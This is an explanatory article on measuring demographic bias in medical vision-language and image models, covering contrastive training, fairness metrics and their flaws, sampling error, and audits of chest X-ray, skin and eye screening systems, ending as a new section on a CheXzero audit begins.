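# Bias and fairness across demographic groups in medical vision-language models

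## What is a medical vision-language model, and how is its fairness measured?

A medical vision-language model is a computer model trained on medical images and text, usually scans paired with the reports or notes that clinicians wrote about them. It can detect signs of disease in a new scan, find scans that match a description, answer questions about an image or draft a report. Like any diagnostic system, it may be more accurate for some patients than for others. To measure fairness, researchers compare its accuracy between groups of patients who share a recorded attribute, such as sex, race, age band, ethnicity or preferred language. They also look for the causes of the differences and for changes in training that might reduce them.

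The two main types of medical vision-language model are contrastive models, which score how well an image and a text match, and generative models, which write text about an image. Fairness methods such as FairCLIP change how contrastive models are trained.

### Learning by matching

Expert labels are scarce in medical imaging because someone with years of training has to examine every scan. In *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced ConVIRT, a method that works around this shortage by training a model to match scans with their written descriptions. Radiologists write these descriptions as part of their routine work, so hospital archives already hold many image-text pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) simplified the method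 and applied it to 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Many later medical systems build on the resulting model, CLIP.

The model trains on batches of N scan-report pairs. An image encoder turns each scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns each report into an embedding of the same size. Scaling every embedding to unit length makes the dot product of two embeddings equal to their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when they point the same way. Comparing every scan with every report fills an N-by-N matrix whose entry $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of scan $i$ and report $j$. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. A batch of 32, the size ConVIRT used, has 32 true pairs and 992 mismatches.

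The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, treats each row of the matrix as a multiple-choice question: which of these N reports belongs to this scan? A softmax (exponentiate every entry, then divide by the row's total) turns the similarities into probabilities, and the loss for that row is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. The columns pose the same question in the other direction, from report to scan. Averaging the two gives the symmetric cross-entropy:

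$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]
$$

ConVIRT has an adjustable weight between the two directions, while CLIP weights them equally. An untrained pair of encoders that assigns equal probability to each of 32 candidates has a loss of log 32, or about 3.5. Training adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the rest fall.

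The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the softmax probabilities. Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and a scan has similarity 0.8 with its own report and 0.5 with each of the other two. At $\tau = 0.1$, the softmax puts 91% of the probability on the right report, and the loss for that row is 0.09. At $\tau = 1$, the same similarities give 40% and a loss of 0.91. When Zhang and colleagues searched for chest X-rays by typed description, the share of top-ten results showing the right abnormality was 57.5% at a temperature of 0.1, 31.0% at 1 and 21.0% at 0.01. Radford and colleagues made CLIP's temperature a learned parameter, starting from 0.07.

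*FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) prints the loss without the softmax or the temperature, although its text describes the usual procedure. Taken literally, this shorter formula would not work, unlike the one above, because it contains no mismatched pairs, and two encoders that mapped every input to the same vector would minimise it.

Two features of this loss matter for fairness. First, it has no term for disease or patient group, so the encoders can lower it by using any information that appears in both the scan and the text and helps tell one pair from another. Clinical notes contain much besides disease. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) reproduces a note from a glaucoma dataset that opens with the patient's age, race, ethnicity and sex, before the diagnosis. (Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness.) Second, the loss treats every off-diagonal pair as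 wrong, even when the two patients have the same disease and nearly identical reports, so the encoders have to use other differences to separate them.

### From matching to diagnosis

A model with this training has never had a list of diagnoses to choose from. Zero-shot classification gets a diagnosis out of it anyway, by comparing the scan with short texts that name the possibilities. CLIP's original version puts all the class names side by side and picks the one most similar to the image. That suits photographs of cats and dogs, but a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, therefore gave their model, CheXzero, two texts for each disease, such as "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) and "no atelectasis". If the scan has similarity $s_+$ with the positive text and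 $s_-$ with the negative one, the probability of disease is

$$
p = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}}
$$

With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.07, that comes to 67%. CheXzero started from CLIP's weights and trained further on 377,110 X-rays with their radiology reports. On 500 test X-rays, it reached an average AUC of 88.9% over five conditions, compared with 93.1% for the best model trained on labels. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. CT-CLIP, the model in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, has since extended the approach to three dimensions and diagnoses whole chest CT volumes with the same positive and negative texts.

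Zero-shot diagnosis depends on the wording of the query. Tiu and colleagues warn that a query naming a condition may do badly if the training reports describe the condition without naming it. Zero-shot diagnosis also depends on the cut-off above which a probability counts as a positive diagnosis. CheXzero's developers chose a separate cut-off for each condition using a labelled validation set, so the procedure still used some labels. The method can also predict attributes other than disease. Given the texts "the patient's sex is male" and "the patient's sex is female", a version of CheXzero trained on full reports identified patients' sex from the X-ray with an AUC of 93.6%.

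A linear probe is the other common way to read out a diagnosis. The researcher freezes the image encoder, runs labelled scans through it, and trains a simple classifier, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, to predict the label. Because the classifier is so simple, good results mean the embedding already held the information in an accessible form. Zhang and colleagues used probes to show what training on reports adds. For pneumonia, a probe on ConVIRT's encoder reached an AUC of 90.7% using 1% of the labels, while a probe on an encoder trained on everyday photographs reached 86.9% using all of them.

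Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification, like linear probing, applies a linear classifier to the image embedding. The zero-shot weights come from the text encoder, while a probe's weights are learned from labelled patients. This matters for fairness because a zero-shot result can inherit flaws from both encoders, while a probe can inherit them only from the image encoder and the labels. Measured performance can also differ considerably. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes, models of the same size reached an AUC of about 80% with a linear probe and about 68% zero-shot. A fairness result for CLIP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

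Generative models take a different route. Their training target is the text itself, one word (or fragment of a word) at a time:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\ \text{image})
$$

The model produces a probability for each next word given the image and the words so far, and the loss is high when the real report's next word had a low probability. Radford and colleagues tried this first but abandoned it because it was inefficient. Their caption-writing model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than one that predicted which words occur, regardless of order, and switching from predicting words to matching images with their captions brought another fourfold gain in efficiency. Generating text allows open-ended output, such as an answer to a question or a paragraph of findings, but it makes fairness harder to measure. A sentence such as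 "mild enlargement of the heart cannot be excluded" has no score, so an evaluator must convert it into a yes or a no before counting errors, and cannot compute an AUC unless the model's probabilities are also available. Some models have features of both designs. BLIP2 learns to translate the output of a frozen image encoder into a form that a language model can use, but Luo and colleagues tested it as an encoder, with a linear probe on its visual features.

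### The chest X-ray collections

Studies in this area often use five public collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, has 377,110 images with free-text reports. CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford, with labels for 14 conditions. PadChest, from Spain, has 160,868 images with Spanish reports. ChestX-ray14 comes from the US National Institutes of Health, and VinDr from hospitals in Vietnam. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so nearly everything known about racial differences in chest X-ray models comes from two American institutions. The other collections allow comparisons by sex and age at most. The labels may also be unreliable. Radiologists labelled 27% of PadChest by hand, but software derived the rest from the reports, along with most labels in the American collections. Luo and colleagues note that 16% of CheXpert's labels for atelectasis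 are marked uncertain. If labels are wrong more often in one group than in another, a model can look biased when it isn't, or the reverse.

### Errors, rankings and cut-offs

Two rates describe the mistakes of a model that labels patients ill or healthy. The true-positive rate is the share of ill patients it labels ill, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it labels ill. Underdiagnosis means labeling an ill patient healthy, and its rate is one minus the true-positive rate. In screening, this error often matters most because a missed patient goes home without treatment. It can also widen an existing gap in diagnosis and treatment. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that Black people in the United States are 4.4 times as likely as white people to have undiagnosed and untreated glaucoma.

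AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing models but also means it can completely fail to reveal underdiagnosis. For example, a model might give three ill patients in one group scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three healthy ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a second group, every score might be 0.2 lower, with the ill patients at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and the healthy ones at 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Within each group, every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 100% in both. But with a shared cut-off of 0.55, the model finds all three ill patients in the first group and only one of three in the second.

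The overall AUC also counts pairs in which the ill patient belongs to one group and the healthy patient to another. The group AUCs leave these pairs out, so the overall AUC is not their average. When Elhabebe and colleagues tested a FairCLIP model on eye photographs from Egypt, its overall AUC was 75.1%, higher than its AUC for either women (73.8%) or men (74.6%).

### Gaps between groups

Two standard measures turn group rates into a single number. With $\hat{y}=1$ for "called ill", $y=1$ for "is ill" and $a$ for a group, the demographic parity difference (DPD) is

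$$
\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a) - \min_a P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a)
$$

This is the largest gap between groups in the share of patients called ill. The equalized odds difference (DEOdds) looks at errors instead:

$$
\text{DEOdds} = \max\left(\max_a \text{TPR}_a - \min_a \text{TPR}_a,\ \ \max_a \text{FPR}_a - \min_a \text{FPR}_a\right)
$$

DEOdds is the largest gap between groups in either true-positive rate or false-positive rate. A DEOdds of 15 points can therefore reflect two very different clinical problems, because the model may miss illness more often in one group or raise more false alarms there, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

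DPD has a more serious defect as a medical measure, which is that it ignores the true diagnosis. If 10% of one group and 30% of another have a disease, a perfect classifier will call 10% of the first group ill and 30% of the second. Its DPD is 20 percentage points, although it has misdiagnosed nobody, while its DEOdds is correctly zero. To reach a DPD of zero, the classifier would have to call the same share of each group ill, say 20%. It would then diagnose the disease in at least 100 healthy people per 1,000 patients in the first group, and miss it in at least 100 ill people per 1,000 in the second.

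Elhabebe and colleagues plotted the rate of glaucoma in each group of Harvard-FairVLMed, the main eye dataset in this field, and found it fairly even by sex and ethnicity but quite uneven by race and language. An accurate model ought to show a DPD above zero there for race and for language. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions makes sense where the goal is to hand out something in equal proportion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives hiring and admissions as examples and sets the criterion aside for predicting reoffending. Diagnosis looks much more like predicting reoffending. A large DPD is still a reason to look at disease rates and error rates, but a fall in DPD is not by itself evidence that patients are better off.

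A useless model can score perfectly on both measures. A classifier that calls everyone ill, or everyone healthy, has a DPD and a DEOdds of zero. This can happen when a zero-shot model has a badly placed cut-off, so any improvement in the two measures needs checking against accuracy.

### Criteria that cannot hold together

Two papers proved that a model usually cannot satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Both were prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The proofs apply to any yes-or-no condition, and one of the papers includes medical testing among its examples.

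*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines three fairness conditions for scores that are meant as probabilities. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that 30% of the patients in each group with a score of 30% are ill. Balance for the positive class requires that ill patients have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class requires the same of healthy patients. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in every group.

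The reason takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the disease rate in a group, $x$ the average score of its ill patients and $y$ the average score of its healthy ones. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its disease rate, so

$$
p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y
$$

The balance conditions fix $x$ and $y$ at the same values for every group. If $x$ is below 1 or $y$ is above 0, the equation then determines $p$, so every group must have the same disease rate. The rates can differ only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of producing the scores, including a doctor's judgement.

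Chouldechova proved a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients called ill who really are ill. It is tied to the error rates by an identity that follows from counting patients:

$$
\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot \text{TPR}
$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different disease rates, they cannot also have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, unless the test is perfect. In the earlier example, the disease rates were 10% and 30%. Suppose a model detects 80% of the ill in both groups, and 60% of its positive results are correct in both. Among 1,000 patients in the first group, it detects 80 of the 100 ill and gives false positives to 53 of the 900 healthy, a false-positive rate of 6%. Among 1,000 in the second, it detects 240 of the 300 ill and gives false positives to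 160 of the 700 healthy, a rate of 23%. Although a positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, a healthy person in the second is nearly four times as likely to get a false positive.

One can equalise the error rates instead. If the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10% in both groups, DEOdds is zero. But a positive call is then right 47% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second, so a doctor who responds to positive calls the same way in both groups will overtreat patients in the first. Which arrangement is fairer depends on whether a positive call leads to a harmless second test or an operation, and no formula can settle that.

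Neither theorem applies to group AUCs, because ranking within a group does not depend on how common the disease is. Groups can therefore have equal AUCs whatever their disease rates. But equal AUCs are a weaker guarantee of fairness, as the shifted scores above show.

### Putting accuracy and equality into one number

Much of the work on fairness in medical vision-language models reports the equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC), which divides the overall AUC by a penalty for differences between groups:

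$$
\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_a \left|\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_a\right|}
$$

The supplementary material to *FairCLIP* argues that a measure should reward both accuracy and fairness, because neither is enough alone in medicine. The formula uses proportions, not percentages. For zero-shot CLIP on the glaucoma data, Luo and colleagues report an overall AUC of 67.84%, with 73.11% for Asian patients, 70.78% for Black patients and 66.02% for white patients. These differ from the overall AUC by 0.0527, 0.0294 and 0.0182, which add up to 0.1003. Dividing 0.6784 by 1 plus that sum gives 0.617, in agreement with the published 61.67%.

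The denominator must have a plus sign. A 2025 paper prints a minus sign instead, which would give a score of 75.4% for the same figures and make the score rise as the differences between groups grow.

Even with the right sign, ES-AUC penalises distance from the overall AUC in either direction, so a group that does better than average lowers the score just as a group that does worse. In the example, more than half of the penalty comes from Asian patients, for whom the model works best, and less than a fifth from White patients, for whom it works worst. Suppose that a change in training lowered the AUC for Asian patients to 67.84% and helped no other group. If the overall AUC stayed the same, ES-AUC would rise from 61.7% to 64.8%, and if the overall AUC fell by half a point, ES-AUC would still rise to 64.0%. Making groups more equal by making results worse for the better-served is called levelling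 down. DPD and DEOdds can also improve this way, since both measure gaps between groups, and lowering the higher value closes a gap just as raising the lower one does.

The sum also grows with the number of groups. If each group's AUC is 3 points from the overall AUC, the overall AUC is divided by 1.06 when there are two groups and by 1.09 when there are three. So ES-AUC cannot fairly be compared between attributes. Luo and colleagues conclude from average ES-AUC scores of 73.5% and 69.6% that their models do best on ethnicity and worst on language. But their data have two ethnic groups and three language groups, so some of the difference comes from the formula.

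Worst-group AUC is simpler. It is the lowest AUC of any group, which is 66.02% in the example. A strong point in its favour is that making the better-served groups worse cannot raise it, unless that somehow helps the worst-served group. However, it doesn't measure how well the model performs for the other groups, and when one group is very small, that group tends to have the lowest AUC by chance alone. Reporting every group's AUC next to the summary takes the most space but is the most informative practice, and both Luo and colleagues and Elhabebe and colleagues do this.

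### How many patients are in the group?

All of these measures are estimates from a limited number of patients, and the groups of most interest are often the smallest. Harvard-FairVLMed has 2,000 test patients. In the full dataset, 1.7% of patients prefer Spanish, which would be about 34 people in the test set if the proportion is the same.

A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the sampling error of an AUC. With $A$ for the AUC, $m$ ill patients and $n$ healthy ones,

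$$
\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{mn}
$$

For an AUC of 0.70 in 34 patients, half of them ill, the numerator is 0.21 + 16 × 0.0485 + 16 × 0.0865 = 2.37. Dividing by 17 × 17 = 289 and taking the square root gives 0.091, or about 9 points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 52% to 88%, which is to say from almost useless to very good. The same calculation for other groups, assuming that the test set mirrors the whole dataset and that half of each group is ill:

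| Group | Share of dataset | Patients in a test set of 2,000 | Standard error of an AUC of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76.9% | 1,538 | 1.3 points |
| Black | 14.9% | 298 | 3.0 points |
| Asian | 8.2% | 164 | 4.1 points |
| Hispanic | 4.0% | 80 | 5.8 points |
| Prefers Spanish | 1.7% | 34 | 9.1 points |

The sampling error of an AUC gap between two groups is larger than that of either group's own AUC. The gap between patients who prefer Spanish and the much larger group who prefer English would have to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. For a 5-point gap to be significant, the Spanish-preferring group would need around 500 test patients. Even the racial differences in the worked example are less precise than reporting them to two decimal places implies. Asian and white patients differ by 7.1 points, but on these assumptions chance alone would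 produce a gap of up to about 8 points in 95 of 100 test sets.

Published margins can hide this. The "±" in these papers usually gives the spread over a few training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same patients, so it leaves out the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. For linear probes on the original CLIP, Luo and colleagues report an AUC of 84.00 ± 0.16 for patients who prefer Spanish. With 34 patients, the sampling error at that AUC is about 7 points, more than forty times the reported margin.

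Error rates are even less reliable. If 17 of the 34 patients are ill, each one changes the group's true-positive rate by 6 points, so a DEOdds of 17 points, about what Luo and colleagues found for language with zero-shot CLIP, can depend on just three patients. Noise also inflates the gap measures on average, because random error in a group's AUC tends to move it further from the overall AUC. If a model were equally accurate for everyone, at 70%, noise from a single group of 34 patients would lower its ES-AUC by about 5 points on average.

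Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat easier, because if a group happens to contain hard cases, they are hard for both models and part of the error cancels. This comparison requires a paired analysis, which can be done by resampling, rather than separate margins of error for each model. Tiu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with replacement from their test X-rays, recomputed each measure on every sample, and used the results to calculate confidence intervals. They did the same for differences between the model and the radiologists. This method can also be applied separately within each demographic group.

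## What was found in earlier systems that read images only?

Before vision-language models, most AI systems for chest X-rays were image classifiers, which take a scan and output a probability for each disease on a fixed list. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that such classifiers miss disease more often in some groups than in others. The result started a dispute about what researchers can conclude from a gap in error rates. The dispute also applies to later audits of vision-language models, such as *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, because they use the same measure.

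### Who was wrongly called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of neural network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a pool of all three, which held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The networks took only the images as input, not the patients' recorded sex, race or age. They learned to predict diseases and a "no finding" label, which applies to an image with no positive disease label.

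For the "no finding" label, a positive prediction means that the patient is healthy. The false-positive rate is therefore the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy. The false-negative rate is the overdiagnosis rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model calls ill. To turn probabilities into decisions, the researchers used one cut-off for all patients, chosen to give the best F1 score, which balances the share of true cases a model detects against the share of its positive predictions that are right.

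In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups usually had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and Black women were also named as a group at particular risk. The highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, and groups with 15 or fewer members were excluded.

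The article shows these rates in charts but does not state the sizes of the gaps in its text. Not all the gaps were large. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, describes the rate for women in CheXpert as only slightly higher than the rate for men.

The findings on race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone, and about 100,000 of its X-rays lack this information because the hospital collected it only from patients admitted to intensive care. In ChestX-ray14, the pattern by sex and age was different, with the highest underdiagnosis rates among men and patients over 80. This may be partly because the test set had only 37 relevant images from patients over 80. ChestX-ray14 also comes from a research hospital that admits patients whose illnesses its scientists are studying, and the dataset's "no finding" label refers to a different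 list of diseases.

Groups with high underdiagnosis rates generally had low overdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered this important evidence that the models were erring towards "healthy" for these patients, because more random mistakes should have raised both rates. Yet a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for young patients than for old ones, because fewer of the young were ill, and for women than for men. Young patients and women also had the higher underdiagnosis rates, which is the kind of conflict between criteria that Chouldechova's theorem predicts.

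### Disease rates and a single cut-off

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not separate bias in the models from bias in the datasets. One reason they give is that the share of people who are ill differs between groups. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of white patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients have the "no finding" label. Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. They argue that with differences like these, a single cut-off should produce unequal error rates even if each disease looks the same in every group.

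Suppose X-rays can look clear, doubtful or abnormal, and there are two groups of patients, A and B. In both groups, 10% of ill patients have a clear X-ray, 30% a doubtful one and 60% an abnormal one. For healthy patients, the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. The groups differ only in that 60% of patients in group A are ill, compared with 40% in group B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of illness for each type of X-ray, and the model calls a patient ill if that probability is above 50%.

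| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients per 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Probability of illness, clear X-ray | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of illness, doubtful X-ray | 60% | 40% |
| Probability of illness, abnormal X-ray | 90% | 80% |
| Underdiagnosis | 60 of 600 (10%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Overdiagnosis | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| AUC | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The model's probabilities are correct in both groups, and it ranks patients equally well in both. The share of ill patients it misses is still four times as high in group B, because a doubtful X-ray falls above the cut-off in group A and below it in group B. For the same reason, overdiagnosis is higher in group A. As Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues say, the inverse pattern they observed is evidence against random noise, but a shared cut-off could also produce it. The gap also depends on the cut-off. At 35%, both groups would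 have an underdiagnosis rate of 10% and an overdiagnosis rate of 40%.

For this to happen, a model must infer the patient's group, or something related to it, from the image. Networks can infer age, sex, and even race.

The difference between Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR closely resembles the example. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of white patients' images are labelled "no finding". At a fixed cut-off, the study's standard classifier underdiagnosed Black patients more than white patients and overdiagnosed them less, but the study found no significant difference in AUC or calibration between the two groups.

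The AUC does vary with age. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found it much lower for older patients, although the 2021 study had found the highest underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR among the youngest. The share of images with "no finding" falls from 63% for patients aged 18 to 40 to 23% for those over 80. A model can therefore be better at telling ill from healthy among young patients and still miss a larger share of those who are ill.

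Bernhardt and colleagues say that such gaps can be corrected, for example by adjusting cut-offs or reweighting the training data. The original article had already discussed using a separate cut-off for each group and listed problems with it. The right value is hard to estimate for a small group, and combining attributes multiplies the number of cut-offs. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, and the clinic would need to know each patient's group. Equalising underdiagnosis alone would be easy, but it could create large gaps in overdiagnosis.

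Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also argued that different disease rates do not excuse the harm. If a model misses more ill Black patients because the disease is less common among Black patients, those patients are still at a disadvantage. The same is true of the 160 ill patients in group B who get no treatment in the example. The gap is real at that cut-off, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at reading X-rays from group B.

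### Errors in the labels

Bernhardt and colleagues considered mislabelling a more serious problem than differing disease rates. Suppose doctors have overlooked disease in 20 of 100 ill patients in one group, so the dataset lists those 20 as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will match the labels and look faultless, while one that detects disease in all 100 will seem to have overdiagnosed 20 people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any such errors would be in both.

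The gaps in the 2021 study are evidence of underdiagnosis only if its test labels are mostly right. But if they are, the training labels are mostly right too, and the models cannot have learned the bias from them. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded only that this experiment could not settle whether the models were fair.

The example also suggests that overlooked disease alone does not explain the 2021 pattern. An accurate model would show extra overdiagnosis in the affected group, but the study found extra underdiagnosis. False disease labels could explain it, because a healthy patient with such a label counts as underdiagnosed when the model correctly finds no disease.

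*Nature Medicine* published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and a reply to both. The 2021 article had already warned that its labels might contain the biases of clinical care, and that the labelling software might work less well for some groups. It suggested that the disparities probably originated in the data and that the models then amplified them. On that view, tracing the bias to the data does not make the models safe to use.

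Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had worked on the original study, helped check the labels in the 2022 follow-up. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three racial categories. The label was correct for only 64.1% of the reports. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

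This is some evidence that label errors did not cause the racial gap, but the check was limited. The radiologist saw only the reports, not the X-rays, and so could not find any disease that the reporting doctor had missed. Also, all 1,200 reports had the "no finding" label, whereas the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from images without that label.

### Foundation models for chest X-rays

The same critics later found disparities using a method that addresses some of their objections. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a proprietary foundation model, a large network that others can adapt to many tasks. The model takes only images as input, but its training used text indirectly, because software had extracted the disease labels from radiology reports. More than 700,000 of its roughly 800,000 training X-rays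 came from India, and the rest from the United States.

The researchers trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the model's embeddings of CheXpert images and compared them with an ordinary network trained end to end on the same images. They resampled the test set to balance age, race and disease rates so that differences in these would not create gaps in performance. They set each model's cut-off to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They measured performance as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

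The classifiers built on the foundation model performed 6.8% to 7.8% worse on "no finding" for women than the average across groups, and 10.7% to 11.6% worse on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) for Black patients. The ordinary network was more accurate overall and had smaller disparities. The AUCs showed a similar pattern, so the cut-off can't fully explain the disparities.

The comparison favours the ordinary network, since all its layers could adapt to the hospital that supplied the test images. The foundation model's developers gave access only to its embeddings, so Glocker and colleagues could not retrain it, which they say may partly explain the disparities. Resampling also could not remove any errors in the test labels, which came from reports.

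Large gaps were still present in 2025. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, analysed 1.3 million chest X-rays with three foundation models: Rad-DINO, which learned from images alone, CheXagent, a vision-language model, and a model from Google. Classifiers trained on their embeddings separated normal from abnormal frontal X-rays with AUCs of 95% to 97%. Even so, there were large gaps between groups. The largest were by age, reaching 27.8 percentage points for underdiagnosis and 29.8 for overdiagnosis. Using a single cut-off for all ages probably accounts for some of this if normal X-rays are as much rarer among older patients in these data as in MIMIC-CXR.

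CheXagent had the smallest average gaps, at 6.7 points for both types of error, while Rad-DINO had the largest average gap for overdiagnosis, at 9.6 points. The models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so these results are not good evidence that training on text makes a model fairer.

### Skin and eyes

In dermatology, the AUC itself differs by skin tone. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found an AUC about 7 points lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. A badly chosen cut-off cannot cause this gap, although a harder mix of cases could. The meta-analysis attributes the gap largely to a shortage of training images of darker skin.

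One small experiment suggests that training on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin may not be enough to make models equally accurate. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained separate models for each group, using the same number of images. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 review, the models for lighter skin were better at distinguishing melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Each set had only 150 images, so the difference could be due to chance in which images were included.

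Results from eye screening are more encouraging. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested several systems in England's national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They report high sensitivity (true-positive rate) for medium-risk and high-risk disease, and equitable performance across population groups. The images came from a working screening service, so this is stronger evidence about clinical use than a test on a public dataset.

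*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports three trials of a commercial product, AEYE-DS. In the first, sex, race and age had no significant effect on accuracy. But the published sensitivity of 92.98% corresponds to detecting 53 of 57 people with the disease. With only four missed cases, a comparison of sensitivity between racial groups could have overlooked even a large difference.

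### Products already on the market

There is much less evidence about most commercial systems. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review of medical imaging in the United States, found that several systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. But few studies of commercial products report the results needed for such comparisons. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 reported both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or race, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group.

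An overall result can hide a lot. The most-studied product, Lunit Insight CXR, reads chest X-rays and had an average sensitivity of 84% in the reviewed studies. Women made up an average of 47% of the patients. Walston and colleagues calculated how low the sensitivity for women could be if every missed case were a woman:

$$
1-\frac{1-0.84}{0.47} \approx 0.66
$$

In the worst case, an overall sensitivity of 84% could mean a sensitivity of only 66% for women. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, as Asian patients typically did in the datasets that recorded race, it could be zero.

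## Do models that match scans with text diagnose some groups worse?

Audits have found that contrastive models work less well for some groups, although these models learn from clinicians' reports without disease labels and so might avoid some of the labelling errors that complicated the results for image classifiers. The evidence is strongest for age in chest X-rays and for sex in eye scans. For race, the results depend on the measure, and even on how researchers get a diagnosis from the model.

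### Underdiagnosis by CheXzero

The largest audit is *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, in which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on all five public X-ray collections. They used zero-shot classification for each condition, with texts such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". They chose the cut-off that maximized the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates on validation images, then compared underdiagnosis rates between groups.

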